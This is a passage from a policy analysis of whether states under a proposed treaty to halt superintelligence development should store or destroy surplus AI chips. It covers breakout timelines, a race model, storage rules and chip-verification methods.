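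The draft has no separate category for a reserve. Under Article V, broken, surplus and decommissioned chips all count as working chips until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction, so a country could not lower its declared total by calling chips scrap. Nor could it destroy chips without witnesses, since it could then hide some and claim they had been destroyed. If inspectors cannot tell whether a group of chips is doing forbidden work, the owner must switch the group off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. The draft doesn't limit how many chips a country may keep switched off or set a date for destroying them, so monitored storage could continue indefinitely.

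However, a country could not lawfully use those chips as insurance. It must give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and in that time it must hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It would therefore lose its reserve just when the agreement had failed. It might not comply, since the chips would still be on its territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to get the bomb.

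The draft also lets its governing council cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no country can build up a stock that would speed a breakout after it leaves the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same rules on surplus chips and withdrawal but no production cap. In the November draft, the council begins with only the United States and China, and either can veto its decisions, including an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The website's version has a 15-member council, which can approve an inspection by majority vote. A government that expected its rival to block inspections would have more reason to want its own reserve.

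### From storage to a trained model

The draft's figure of 7.3 days for 16 H100s to perform 10²² operations implies about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. If N chips work together on a run of C operations, the run takes

C / (N × 10¹⁵) seconds

100,000 chips would reach the legal limit of 10²⁴ in 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. But crossing that limit would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set it below the most advanced models of 2025 as a precaution, and they stress that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. The table therefore includes a run 500 times larger than the limit.

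| Chips working together | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 6 days |

These times assume the chips run at half their theoretical speed and the work divides evenly among them. A real project would take longer, because engineers experiment before the main run and chips fail during it.

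They also assume that the chips are already running. A state that has stored its chips must first put them back in racks, connect them with fast cables, and supply power and cooling. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The best evidence on how long installation takes comes from a commercial project. In October 2024 Nvidia announced that it and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built a data centre for 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, and that training had started 19 days after the first rack arrived. Both companies had an interest in advertising their speed, the equipment was new, and training may have begun before every chip was in place. A government restoring chips from a warehouse would have to test them and replace any that had failed, so it would probably take longer than 19 days.

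| What the state has kept | Preparation | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips running under inspection | Little, unless it must replace slow cables | Hours | 2 months |
| 100,000 stored chips and an empty data centre with power | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 100,000 stored chips and no data centre | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| No chips and no chip industry | Perhaps a decade | Perhaps a decade | Perhaps a decade |

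For the smaller training run, getting the chips out of storage takes nearly all the time. For the larger one, training takes longer than reinstallation if a building is ready. Switching the chips off and moving them next door would therefore delay a serious breakout by only a few weeks. Without a building ready, the delay would be about 100 days longer. The last row is a judgement by Scher and colleagues, who show no calculation for it, and it applies only if the world has also dismantled its chip factories.

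Other countries would have to notice a run, agree on a response and act within these times. The draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The country must also open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request. Those deadlines are short enough for a run that takes two months, but a three-hour run would be over before any of them passed.

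Inspectors can work out when a state's nuclear programme will have enough material for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) note in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that there is no comparable science for predicting what an AI training run will produce. Analysts can therefore calculate how long a state would need to perform a given number of computing operations, but not how long it would need to build a dangerous system.

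### Two fears with opposite remedies

Many people in government worry mainly about a rival. In 2025 an interviewer asked Vice-President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well, according to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse. A reserve of chips addresses that fear of being caught disarmed in much the same way as Schell's factories were meant to. If a country could start its own training run soon after a rival started one, the rival would expect a short lead at best and have less reason to cheat.

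In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Scher (2025) argued that nuclear weapons give a country a strategic advantage, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builder along with everyone else. If he is right, a country that responds to cheating by building its own superintelligence gains nothing and creates a second dangerous project.

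Most governments would probably feel both fears, and a rough calculation shows how they might trade off. Suppose a rival breaks the agreement and starts to train a superintelligence. Let c be the chance that a project loses control of its AI, which costs every country 100. If the rival keeps control, it dominates the other country, which costs that country D. If the other country races as well, either project may lose control, and if neither does, each country has an even chance of winning. The other country's expected loss is

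100c + (1 − c)D if the rival goes ahead alone, and

100[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − c)²D/2 if both race.

Racing is better when c is less than D / (200 − D). If domination is half as bad as losing control (D = 50), the threshold is one in three.

| Chance that a project loses control | Loss if the rival goes ahead alone | Loss if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 39 |
| 33% | 67 | 67 |
| 50% | 75 | 81 |

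According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. They consider this risk unacceptable. Yet a government that accepted the figure, and thought domination by its rival half as bad as extinction, would still do better to race once the rival had started. A 10 per cent estimate therefore does not by itself make a matching reserve worthless.

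The result depends on the assumptions. A government that thinks extinction far worse than foreign domination should use a lower D, and if D is 10 it should race only when the risk is below about 5 per cent. If racing made both countries careless and raised each project's risk from 10 to 30 per cent, the loss would be 63 instead of 39, and the country would do better to hold back. However, the formula treats the two risks as independent, so it overstates the danger added by the second project if both use the same methods and would fail for the same reasons.

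The threat to race might deter a cheat even if nobody should carry it out. A government that breaks the agreement presumably believes it can control its AI and wants to be first, so it would gain less if others followed at once. But the threat is least believable from a government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, since by its own account it would be helping to destroy itself.

MIRI sees a matching response as one way the agreement could fail. In a post about countries outside the agreement, it predicted that if one country raced to build superintelligence, others would probably try to sabotage the project. But countries with their own hardware might instead abandon the agreement and race too, if they doubted that sabotage would work. By this reasoning, chips kept in case others cheat make it easier for one breakout to lead to several.

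### Whether a lead can be reversed

Even a government that fears only domination needs to know whether it could catch up. In the race model, two countries with equal reserves of warheads end up level after some months, because a warhead added late counts as much as one added early. AI may be different, because a country with a model that is good at AI research could use it to build a better one, and its lead would grow. Scher and colleagues think this feedback loop might produce AI well beyond human ability within months or a few years.

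Suppose two countries each have 100,000 stored chips and an empty data centre, and one breaks the agreement. It finishes the larger training run after 77 days. If the other country takes two weeks to notice and decide to respond, the second finishes its own run two weeks after the first. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly the first country can turn its model into military power, which nobody can tell in advance. The second country's reserve would work if this took a year, but not if the model could disable its data centres within a week.

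Companies have so far been able to catch up quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But that estimate describes a period when people did most of the research, so it is weaker evidence about a race in which AI does the research.

A trained model also lasts longer than the violation that produced it. If a state loads stored warheads onto missiles and then gives in to pressure, it can remove the extra threat by putting them back. But a state that trains a model on stored chips still has the model after returning them, and can copy it. Inspecting the chips would not reveal the training because, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note, computations leave no physical traces. Seals that reveal a removal weeks later are therefore less useful for chips than for warheads.

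### Better software and ageing chips

Warheads in deep storage lose their tritium, and old tanks rust. Chips wear out too, but better software could raise the value of a chip reserve faster than wear reduces it.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, it would be one twenty-seventh of today's level, and 100,000 stored chips could do what takes 2.7 million today. A training run that now takes 58 days would take about two on the same chips. Two-thirds of the remaining chips would have to fail every year to cancel this effect.

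It is unclear how fast chips fail. MIRI wrote in a post about cheating that chips burn out with time and use, but that it knew of no good estimate of how long this takes. The draft assumes that chips typically last only a few years in service. But owners replace some working chips because newer ones are faster and use less power, and the replaced chips could still train a forbidden model. A chip that is switched off probably also wears more slowly than one that runs all day. If so, storage would preserve a reserve that civilian use would gradually wear out.

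The draft tries to slow software progress by banning research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. MIRI offered an uncertain guess that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, progress would fall to about a third of its present rate. If it then took three years to make what is now one year's gain, 100,000 chips would be equivalent to 300,000 after three years instead of 2.7 million. The ban would be hard to enforce by monitoring chips, because about two-thirds of the recent innovations in one early study needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

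Faster software would also undermine the rest of the agreement, even if the declared reserve were destroyed. After three years of progress at the old rate, the 16 H100s that anyone may keep without inspection could match a run of 10²⁴ operations in 27 days instead of two years.

### Hidden chips and new ones

Inspectors would not find every chip. MIRI guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. The larger training run would take 19 months with 10,000 and 12 days with 500,000, so the estimate could support almost any view of the danger. The upper figure overstates the danger because one project would be unlikely to control every hidden chip. A project that did would need 350 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal from satellites.

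Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Scher worried that the United States and China might both set some chips aside for secret projects before inspectors arrived.

For a government that fears domination by a rival, the risk of hidden chips is the best reason to keep a reserve. Suppose two countries have a million declared chips each, and one of them hides another 100,000. If both destroy their declared chips, the cheat has the only large stock in the world, but if both store them, its advantage is 10 per cent. That difference doesn't matter to a government that fears losing control of AI, because the hidden chips are just as dangerous whether or not anyone can match them.

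New production would also matter, as it did in Iran, where newly built centrifuges soon outnumbered the stored ones. But AI chips are much harder to make than centrifuges. Scher thought roughly three factories produced nearly all of their main processors, so inspectors could count what left the factories. Most countries could not replace a chip reserve they had destroyed, so stored chips matter more than Iran's stored centrifuges did.

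The exceptions are the countries that can make chips or rely on allies that do. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print them. China's industry is still developing. If both sides destroyed their stocks and kept their factories, the United States and its partners could probably rebuild first. China would therefore have more reason to insist on storing chips instead of destroying them, or on closing the factories too. Russia and the United States have a similar problem with stored warheads and working production lines.

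### Stopping the cheat

A country facing a breakout can also try to stop it. The draft lists sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, and then, as a last resort, cyber attacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. These responses make sense under either fear, and they require time but no reserve of chips. Stored chips give every potential cheat a shorter route to a trained model, so they weaken a strategy that depends on intervention.

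MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which aims to make a breakout fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the cheater regret it. Punishment is little use against superintelligence because, if the danger is real, nobody will be left to impose it. The draft therefore relies on denial. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that gathering chips in declared facilities would make them easier to destroy if a country kept breaking the treaty.

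Critics of stored warheads such as Schelling worried that a few storehouses would be easy targets, and the argument that a reserve reassures governments depends on the reserve surviving an attack. A government that fears only uncontrolled AI can accept storing chips where others could destroy them overnight, but one that fears domination cannot treat those chips as insurance and may hide some somewhere safer.

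It is also doubtful that anyone would attack data centres in the United States or China. Under the draft, members are not supposed to regard a measured strike as a provocation, but a nuclear-armed country under bombardment may not see it that way. The precedents the draft cites are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Enforcement is less believable against the two countries that would lead the agreement than against weaker ones.

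### The case for storing the chips

Chips are private property with a large civilian market, whereas governments own their warheads and have no peaceful use for them. At mid-2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. Scher compared the market for ozone-depleting chemicals, about $10 billion when governments restricted them, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion to show how much larger the interests are than in earlier bans. The comparison mixes yearly sales with the value of a company, but the difference in scale is clear. Owners and governments will resist destroying this much equipment, particularly if they are not yet convinced of the danger. They would give up less at the start by storing it, as Nepal's Maoists did with their weapons.

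Stored chips could also be returned to safe use later. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a security device that would block forbidden computations and disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop such controls to withstand a capable state, and they hope that engineers could fit them to existing chips in one to two years. If that works, governments that had stored their chips could use them again, while governments that had destroyed them would have to buy new ones. This argument supports storing chips for a few years so that the controls can be added, but not keeping a permanent reserve.

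A third use would be to find out what a hidden project might achieve. An international authority could run a closely supervised project with as many chips as it thought a cheat might have. MIRI has mixed feelings about this. Its post compared the idea to ordinary security testing, but also to chasing "a ghost off of a cliff", because the supervised project could itself lose control.

These arguments are strongest for governments that expect a short pause, doubt that inspectors will find everything, and worry more about each other than about the technology.

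### The case for destroying them

Supporters of destroying the chips can argue that it would give other countries more time to respond to a breakout. They would have weeks or months if the chips were stored, but might have a decade in a world without AI chips or chip factories. Scher and colleagues accept this, but prefer to keep the chips because they believe inspectors can monitor them and are not convinced that the extra time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips".

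That reasoning is a good argument against destroying chips in use, but a much weaker one for chips in storage, because their owners have already accepted the loss from switching them off. If the chips were destroyed, the owners would lose the chance to use them later. After a few years that chance is worth little commercially, because newer chips would be cheaper to run. An old chip can still train a forbidden model, however, so over time a stored chip loses more of its value to an honest owner than to one who intends to cheat.

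The same gap appears in an exchange below MIRI's post on cheating. A reader feared that a ban would leave many useless chips available to drug cartels. Someone replied on behalf of MIRI that most chips would stay in lawful use, so they would still have a strong legal market. Stored surplus would have no such market, and it would need guarding for as long as it existed.

Even permitted use depends on a judgement that may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues allowed chips to run existing models because, as of August 2025, those models were not obviously able to advance AI research much themselves. Models have become far more capable since then. If a government no longer trusted that judgement, it would have to switch off many more chips, and the surplus would be much larger than Scher and colleagues expected.

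A longer halt also leaves more time for the agreement to collapse while chips are in storage. If the risk of collapse were 3 per cent a year, it would be 46 per cent over 20 years. After a collapse, rivals with stored warheads may build up slowly and reach a new balance, but rivals with stored chips could within months make several hurried attempts to build the system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

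Destroying stored chips would not remove the danger alone. Hidden chips would remain, factories could make new ones, and a country that destroyed its chips while a rival kept some would be exposed to the domination it feared. The case for destruction is much stronger if both sides destroy their surplus together, under inspection, and also limit production. It is strongest for governments that believe a second superintelligence project would make them less safe, because they would be giving up a response they should never want to use.

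## Can storage rules keep the insurance and slow a breakout?

States that cannot agree to destroy their surplus chips could still agree on how to store them. In the race model, a cheating state's lead equals the speed at which it returns its reserve to service multiplied by its rival's delay, up to the size of the reserve. Storage rules can shrink the reserve, slow its return to service, or put it where its owner cannot reach it alone. Each change also weakens the insurance, because an honest state would need the same reserve if its rival cheated.

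Most of the rules have some precedent in arms control, but no state has applied any of them to AI chips.

| Rule | Closest precedent | What no state appears to have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the reserve | CFE Treaty and New START limits on totals that included equipment out of service | A reserve capped as a share of the force in service |
| Equal reactivation speeds | CFE Treaty limits on how many tanks each group could take out of storage at once | Equal preparation times |
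| Separate storage of parts | Soviet promise in 1991 to store tanks and artillery separately | Inspected separation of chips from cables and power equipment |
| Storage abroad or joint custody | Iran's shipment of enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 | A reserve that rivals hold jointly and can reclaim |
| Matching release | 1936 London Naval Treaty, whose members could exceed its limits if outsiders did | Matching release from monitored storage |
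| Destruction in stages | CFE Treaty timetable, with dates fixed in advance | Stages that depend on growing confidence |
| Production capacity instead of stock | American plans for a responsive infrastructure | An agreement that trades stored arms for limited production |

### Smaller and slower reserves

A cap on storage limits the damage from an open breakout, however fast the cheat moves. With a store of 20 warheads, for example, the cheat's lead is at most 120 to 100. But the cap also limits the victim's response if the cheat has hidden weapons. If the cheat has hidden another 100, it can deploy 220 against the victim's 120, which already includes the victim's whole store.

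It is hard to choose a baseline for limiting a chip reserve, because the draft treaty bans large training runs and so leaves no permitted level of training to set the reserve as a share of. Negotiators could instead use the number of chips in permitted work and allow, say, 100,000 in storage for every million running existing models. But the owner could also switch those million chips to training, and they would already be installed. A cap on stored chips would therefore do little unless inspectors could also tell what the running chips are doing. An owner could evade the cap by declaring spare chips to be in use and giving them trivial work.

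Equal reactivation speeds would stop one side from using its reserve much sooner than the other. Negotiators could limit those speeds by capping the empty data-centre space each state keeps, since stored chips are useless without somewhere to run them. Seven megawatts of spare power would supply 10,000 H100s, not counting cooling, and a state that wanted to run more would have to build more capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A state could therefore secretly prepare several small sites and divide a training run among them. Even if every state complied, the cap would slow a victim's recovery as much as it would slow a breakout.

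The same limit would do more to slow a breakout than storing chips apart from their cables and power equipment, because a new data centre takes months to build. Network cables and switches are ordinary commercial goods, so a state could quietly buy a second set, and an agreement could not ban them without harming every other data centre. Storing them apart is useful mainly for warning, because inspectors who see the chips and the equipment moving towards the same place have less reason to accept an innocent explanation.

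### Two states with unequal stocks

Rules that sound equal can affect unequal states very differently. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them to China. Suppose, then, that country A has ten million H100-equivalents, country B has one million, and both agree to store some and destroy the rest.

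Three rules would each leave B with 100,000 chips. Under a rule of equal numbers, A also keeps 100,000. Under equal percentages, both keep 10 per cent, so A has a million. Under equal reactivation rates, both still keep 10 per cent, but neither can return more than 5,000 chips a day to service. The table gives the time A and B would each need for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at the speed per chip assumed earlier. The first two rows leave out installation time.

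| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A finishes after | B finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100,000 | 100,000 | 58 days | 58 days |
| Equal percentages | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| Equal reactivation rates | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 48 days | 68 days |

The run would occupy one chip for about 5.8 million days. A adds 5,000 chips a day and finishes on day 48. B adds chips at the same rate until its store is empty on day 20, then needs another 48 days with its 100,000 chips.

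Equal numbers would benefit B most, turning its tenfold disadvantage into parity. A might refuse, since it would have to destroy 9.9 million chips while B destroyed 900,000. But states have accepted unequal destruction before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because both had agreed to a limit of zero.

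Equal percentages favour A, which keeps its tenfold lead and could finish the run before B had decided how to respond. B might still sign if it expected A's lead to grow without an agreement, but it would have reason to resent the terms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan later demanded parity, and in 1934 it announced it would leave the treaty.

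Equal rates would keep the two countries level for the first 20 days, but by day 100 A would have five times as many chips running. Both could complete a run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. This rule may be the easiest compromise, because A keeps its property and B has weeks rather than days to react. If the countries had equal numbers of chips as well as the same daily limit, each would need 68 days.

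Hidden chips would change all three results. If each country concealed 1 per cent of its original stock, A would have 100,000 hidden chips and B would have 10,000. A rule of equal numbers would then leave A with 200,000 chips in total and B with 110,000. B therefore needs a more accurate count of A's chips than A needs of B's. No such count exists yet. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to particular companies, and that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

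### Who can open the store

If the chips were stored in a third country, a state that wanted to break out would have to persuade the host to release its chips or attack the host to take them. But relying on the host would also make the chips poor insurance if the host hesitated, gave in to pressure from the rival or wanted the chips for itself. A state could undermine the arrangement by insisting on a host that it expected to control. The two rivals should not store their chips on each other's territory either, since a state that broke out could seize its victim's reserve.

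Joint custody has a similar weakness. A store with one lock for each state is safe as long as both want it shut, but a state that cheats would never unlock its victim's reserve. Its soldiers can also break the other state's lock on any store in its territory.

A right of matching release is meant to solve the victim's problem by letting the other parties take back as many chips as a withdrawing party had. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires a departing state to give up its large clusters and gives the remaining members no right to use theirs. Matching release would need a trigger that the cheating state could not block, such as formal withdrawal, the expulsion of inspectors or the removal of chips without notice. The draft requires 14 days' notice and official approval for any transfer, so moving chips out of a depot unannounced would already be a clear breach. But if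 the council had to confirm the breach, the United States or China could veto the finding under the draft.

The London Naval Treaty shows how this can go wrong. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised its limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons after Japan, which had not signed, refused to disclose its building plans. They were right to suspect Japan, but the new limit was still well below the ships of more than 60,000 tons that Japan was secretly building. Matching works only if the other states know what they have to match. A state that trained a model on hidden chips might trigger no release, while a false alarm could start a race between two honest states. And if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, matching release would legally permit a second dangerous project.

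### Reserves that shrink

States could also keep a large reserve at first and destroy it in stages as they came to trust the agreement, much as Jerome Wiesner proposed for arms in supervised depots. The reserve would then provide the most insurance when states knew least about each other. A state could exploit the plan by destroying its oldest chips first, so each stage should be measured by computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

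Better software makes the timetable more urgent, and a plan that waited for confidence to grow before cutting the reserve could easily fall behind. If the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds a year, a reserve of 100,000 chips would have to shrink to about 33,000 after one year and 3,700 after three to keep the potential for breakout the same. If a research ban slowed that progress to a third of its pace, the states would still need to destroy about 31 per cent of the remaining reserve each year.

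It might also wait a long time, because governments can always ask for more proof. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government had chosen its number by judging politically how much doubt to accept, not from seismology, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. A fixed timetable with a right to pause after a specified breach would give opponents fewer chances to delay than requiring a new decision at every stage.

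Limited production capacity could replace the reserve. A factory that made 10,000 chips a month would need ten months to replace 100,000 stored ones. If a state had no stock and added each new chip to the larger training run as soon as it was made, the run would take about six months, compared with 58 days using the full reserve. The delay would give other countries time to respond, but an honest state would have to wait just as long for its insurance. It would also have to keep the factory working, and the American experience with plutonium cores suggests that production capacity is easily lost.

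A state could defeat this rule by building a larger factory than it needed or diverting chips meant for permitted work. Scher and colleagues would require their council's consensus before any state could transfer chip-making equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a secret factory cannot yet make advanced AI chips because the work is too large and complex. Production is already divided among countries, somewhat as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed distributing nuclear plants. Three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and two of them are South Korean. But most of the important suppliers are in the United States or allied countries, so the division would reassure the United States more than China.

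### What inspection gives away

All these rules depend on inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack or outbuild. The two sides cannot make a deal if one needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow.

Their condition for compliance shows why speed matters. Leaving out their discount for future gains, a state will not cheat in secret if

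[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a state's effort to arm succeeds within a short period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the state loses when others learn of the cheating, G is what it gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If λ is 10 per cent, monitors need at least a 22 per cent chance of detection. If a faster reserve raises λ to 20 per cent, they need about 63 per cent. An owner that could safely allow enough inspection for only a 50 per cent chance of detection could sign an agreement covering the slow reserve but not the fast one. Storage rules that slow a reserve thus reduce the need for intrusive inspection.

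Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a violation of the same size changes the balance less. The same reasoning supports keeping some chips in reserve, at least for governments that worry mainly about a rival's lead.

Their clearest example of the danger is Iraq after 1991. To prove he had no banned weapons, Saddam Hussein would have had to let inspectors into his palaces and the office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the risk that inspections posed to the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes, and American leaders took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. A government that bars inspectors from a military data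 centre might likewise be hiding something other than a training run.

The INF negotiators found a way round the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty limited access, and a sensor at one missile factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ widely in period, weapons and countries, and whose arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They conclude that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial share of all arms control failures.

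A warehouse of switched-off chips should be easier to open to inspectors than a working data centre, because it contains little other sensitive information. Checking limits on reactivation speed is more likely to expose secrets. Daley warns that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. They would need this information to confirm equal reactivation rates. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes a related problem: to prove that a weapon is absent from its military bases, the owner must reveal where the bases are. Chip owners could reduce both risks by putting depots far from military sites and reporting only whether spare data-centre capacity was below the limit.

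An international custodian might keep such information from the rival, but only if both sides trusted the custodian. American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, so a state that a leak could harm has reason to be wary.

### What inspectors can check now

Stored chips are the easier part of the problem. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research (March 2026), inspectors could start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. In the full study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart expect joint monitoring of everything entering or leaving a data centre to be highly feasible in less than two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Governments could practise some of this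 before any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods such as video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, although it stresses that these methods detect violations and cannot enforce compliance alone.

Chips that return to work are much harder to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted. Others are looking for simpler methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, so the two sides need not trust the same processor. It does not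 address which computations an agreement should allow.

A meter inside each chip could count its operations, and a lock could stop the chip when its permission ran out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design with 10,000 tiny security circuits that would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. But he cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Chips already in storage would need added devices instead of built-in circuits. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and use it to report a false location.

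Until such locks work against a government, seals and cameras can only raise an alarm. A host seizing its chips can expel the inspectors, cut the video feed and start loading lorries the same day. Ansari considers reliable evidence of tampering a reasonable standard, as in nuclear inspections, because no device is completely tamper-proof. Whether that is enough depends on how much time remains after the alarm. If an empty data centre was ready, live cameras would give other countries about 11 weeks before 100,000 stored chips could complete the larger training run. If inspectors instead checked the seals once a month, four of those weeks might pass before they noticed. Daley points out that detection is no longer a warning once someone has trained and copied a model, so if a few days of training were enough, an alarm would come too late unless reinstalling the chips was slow.
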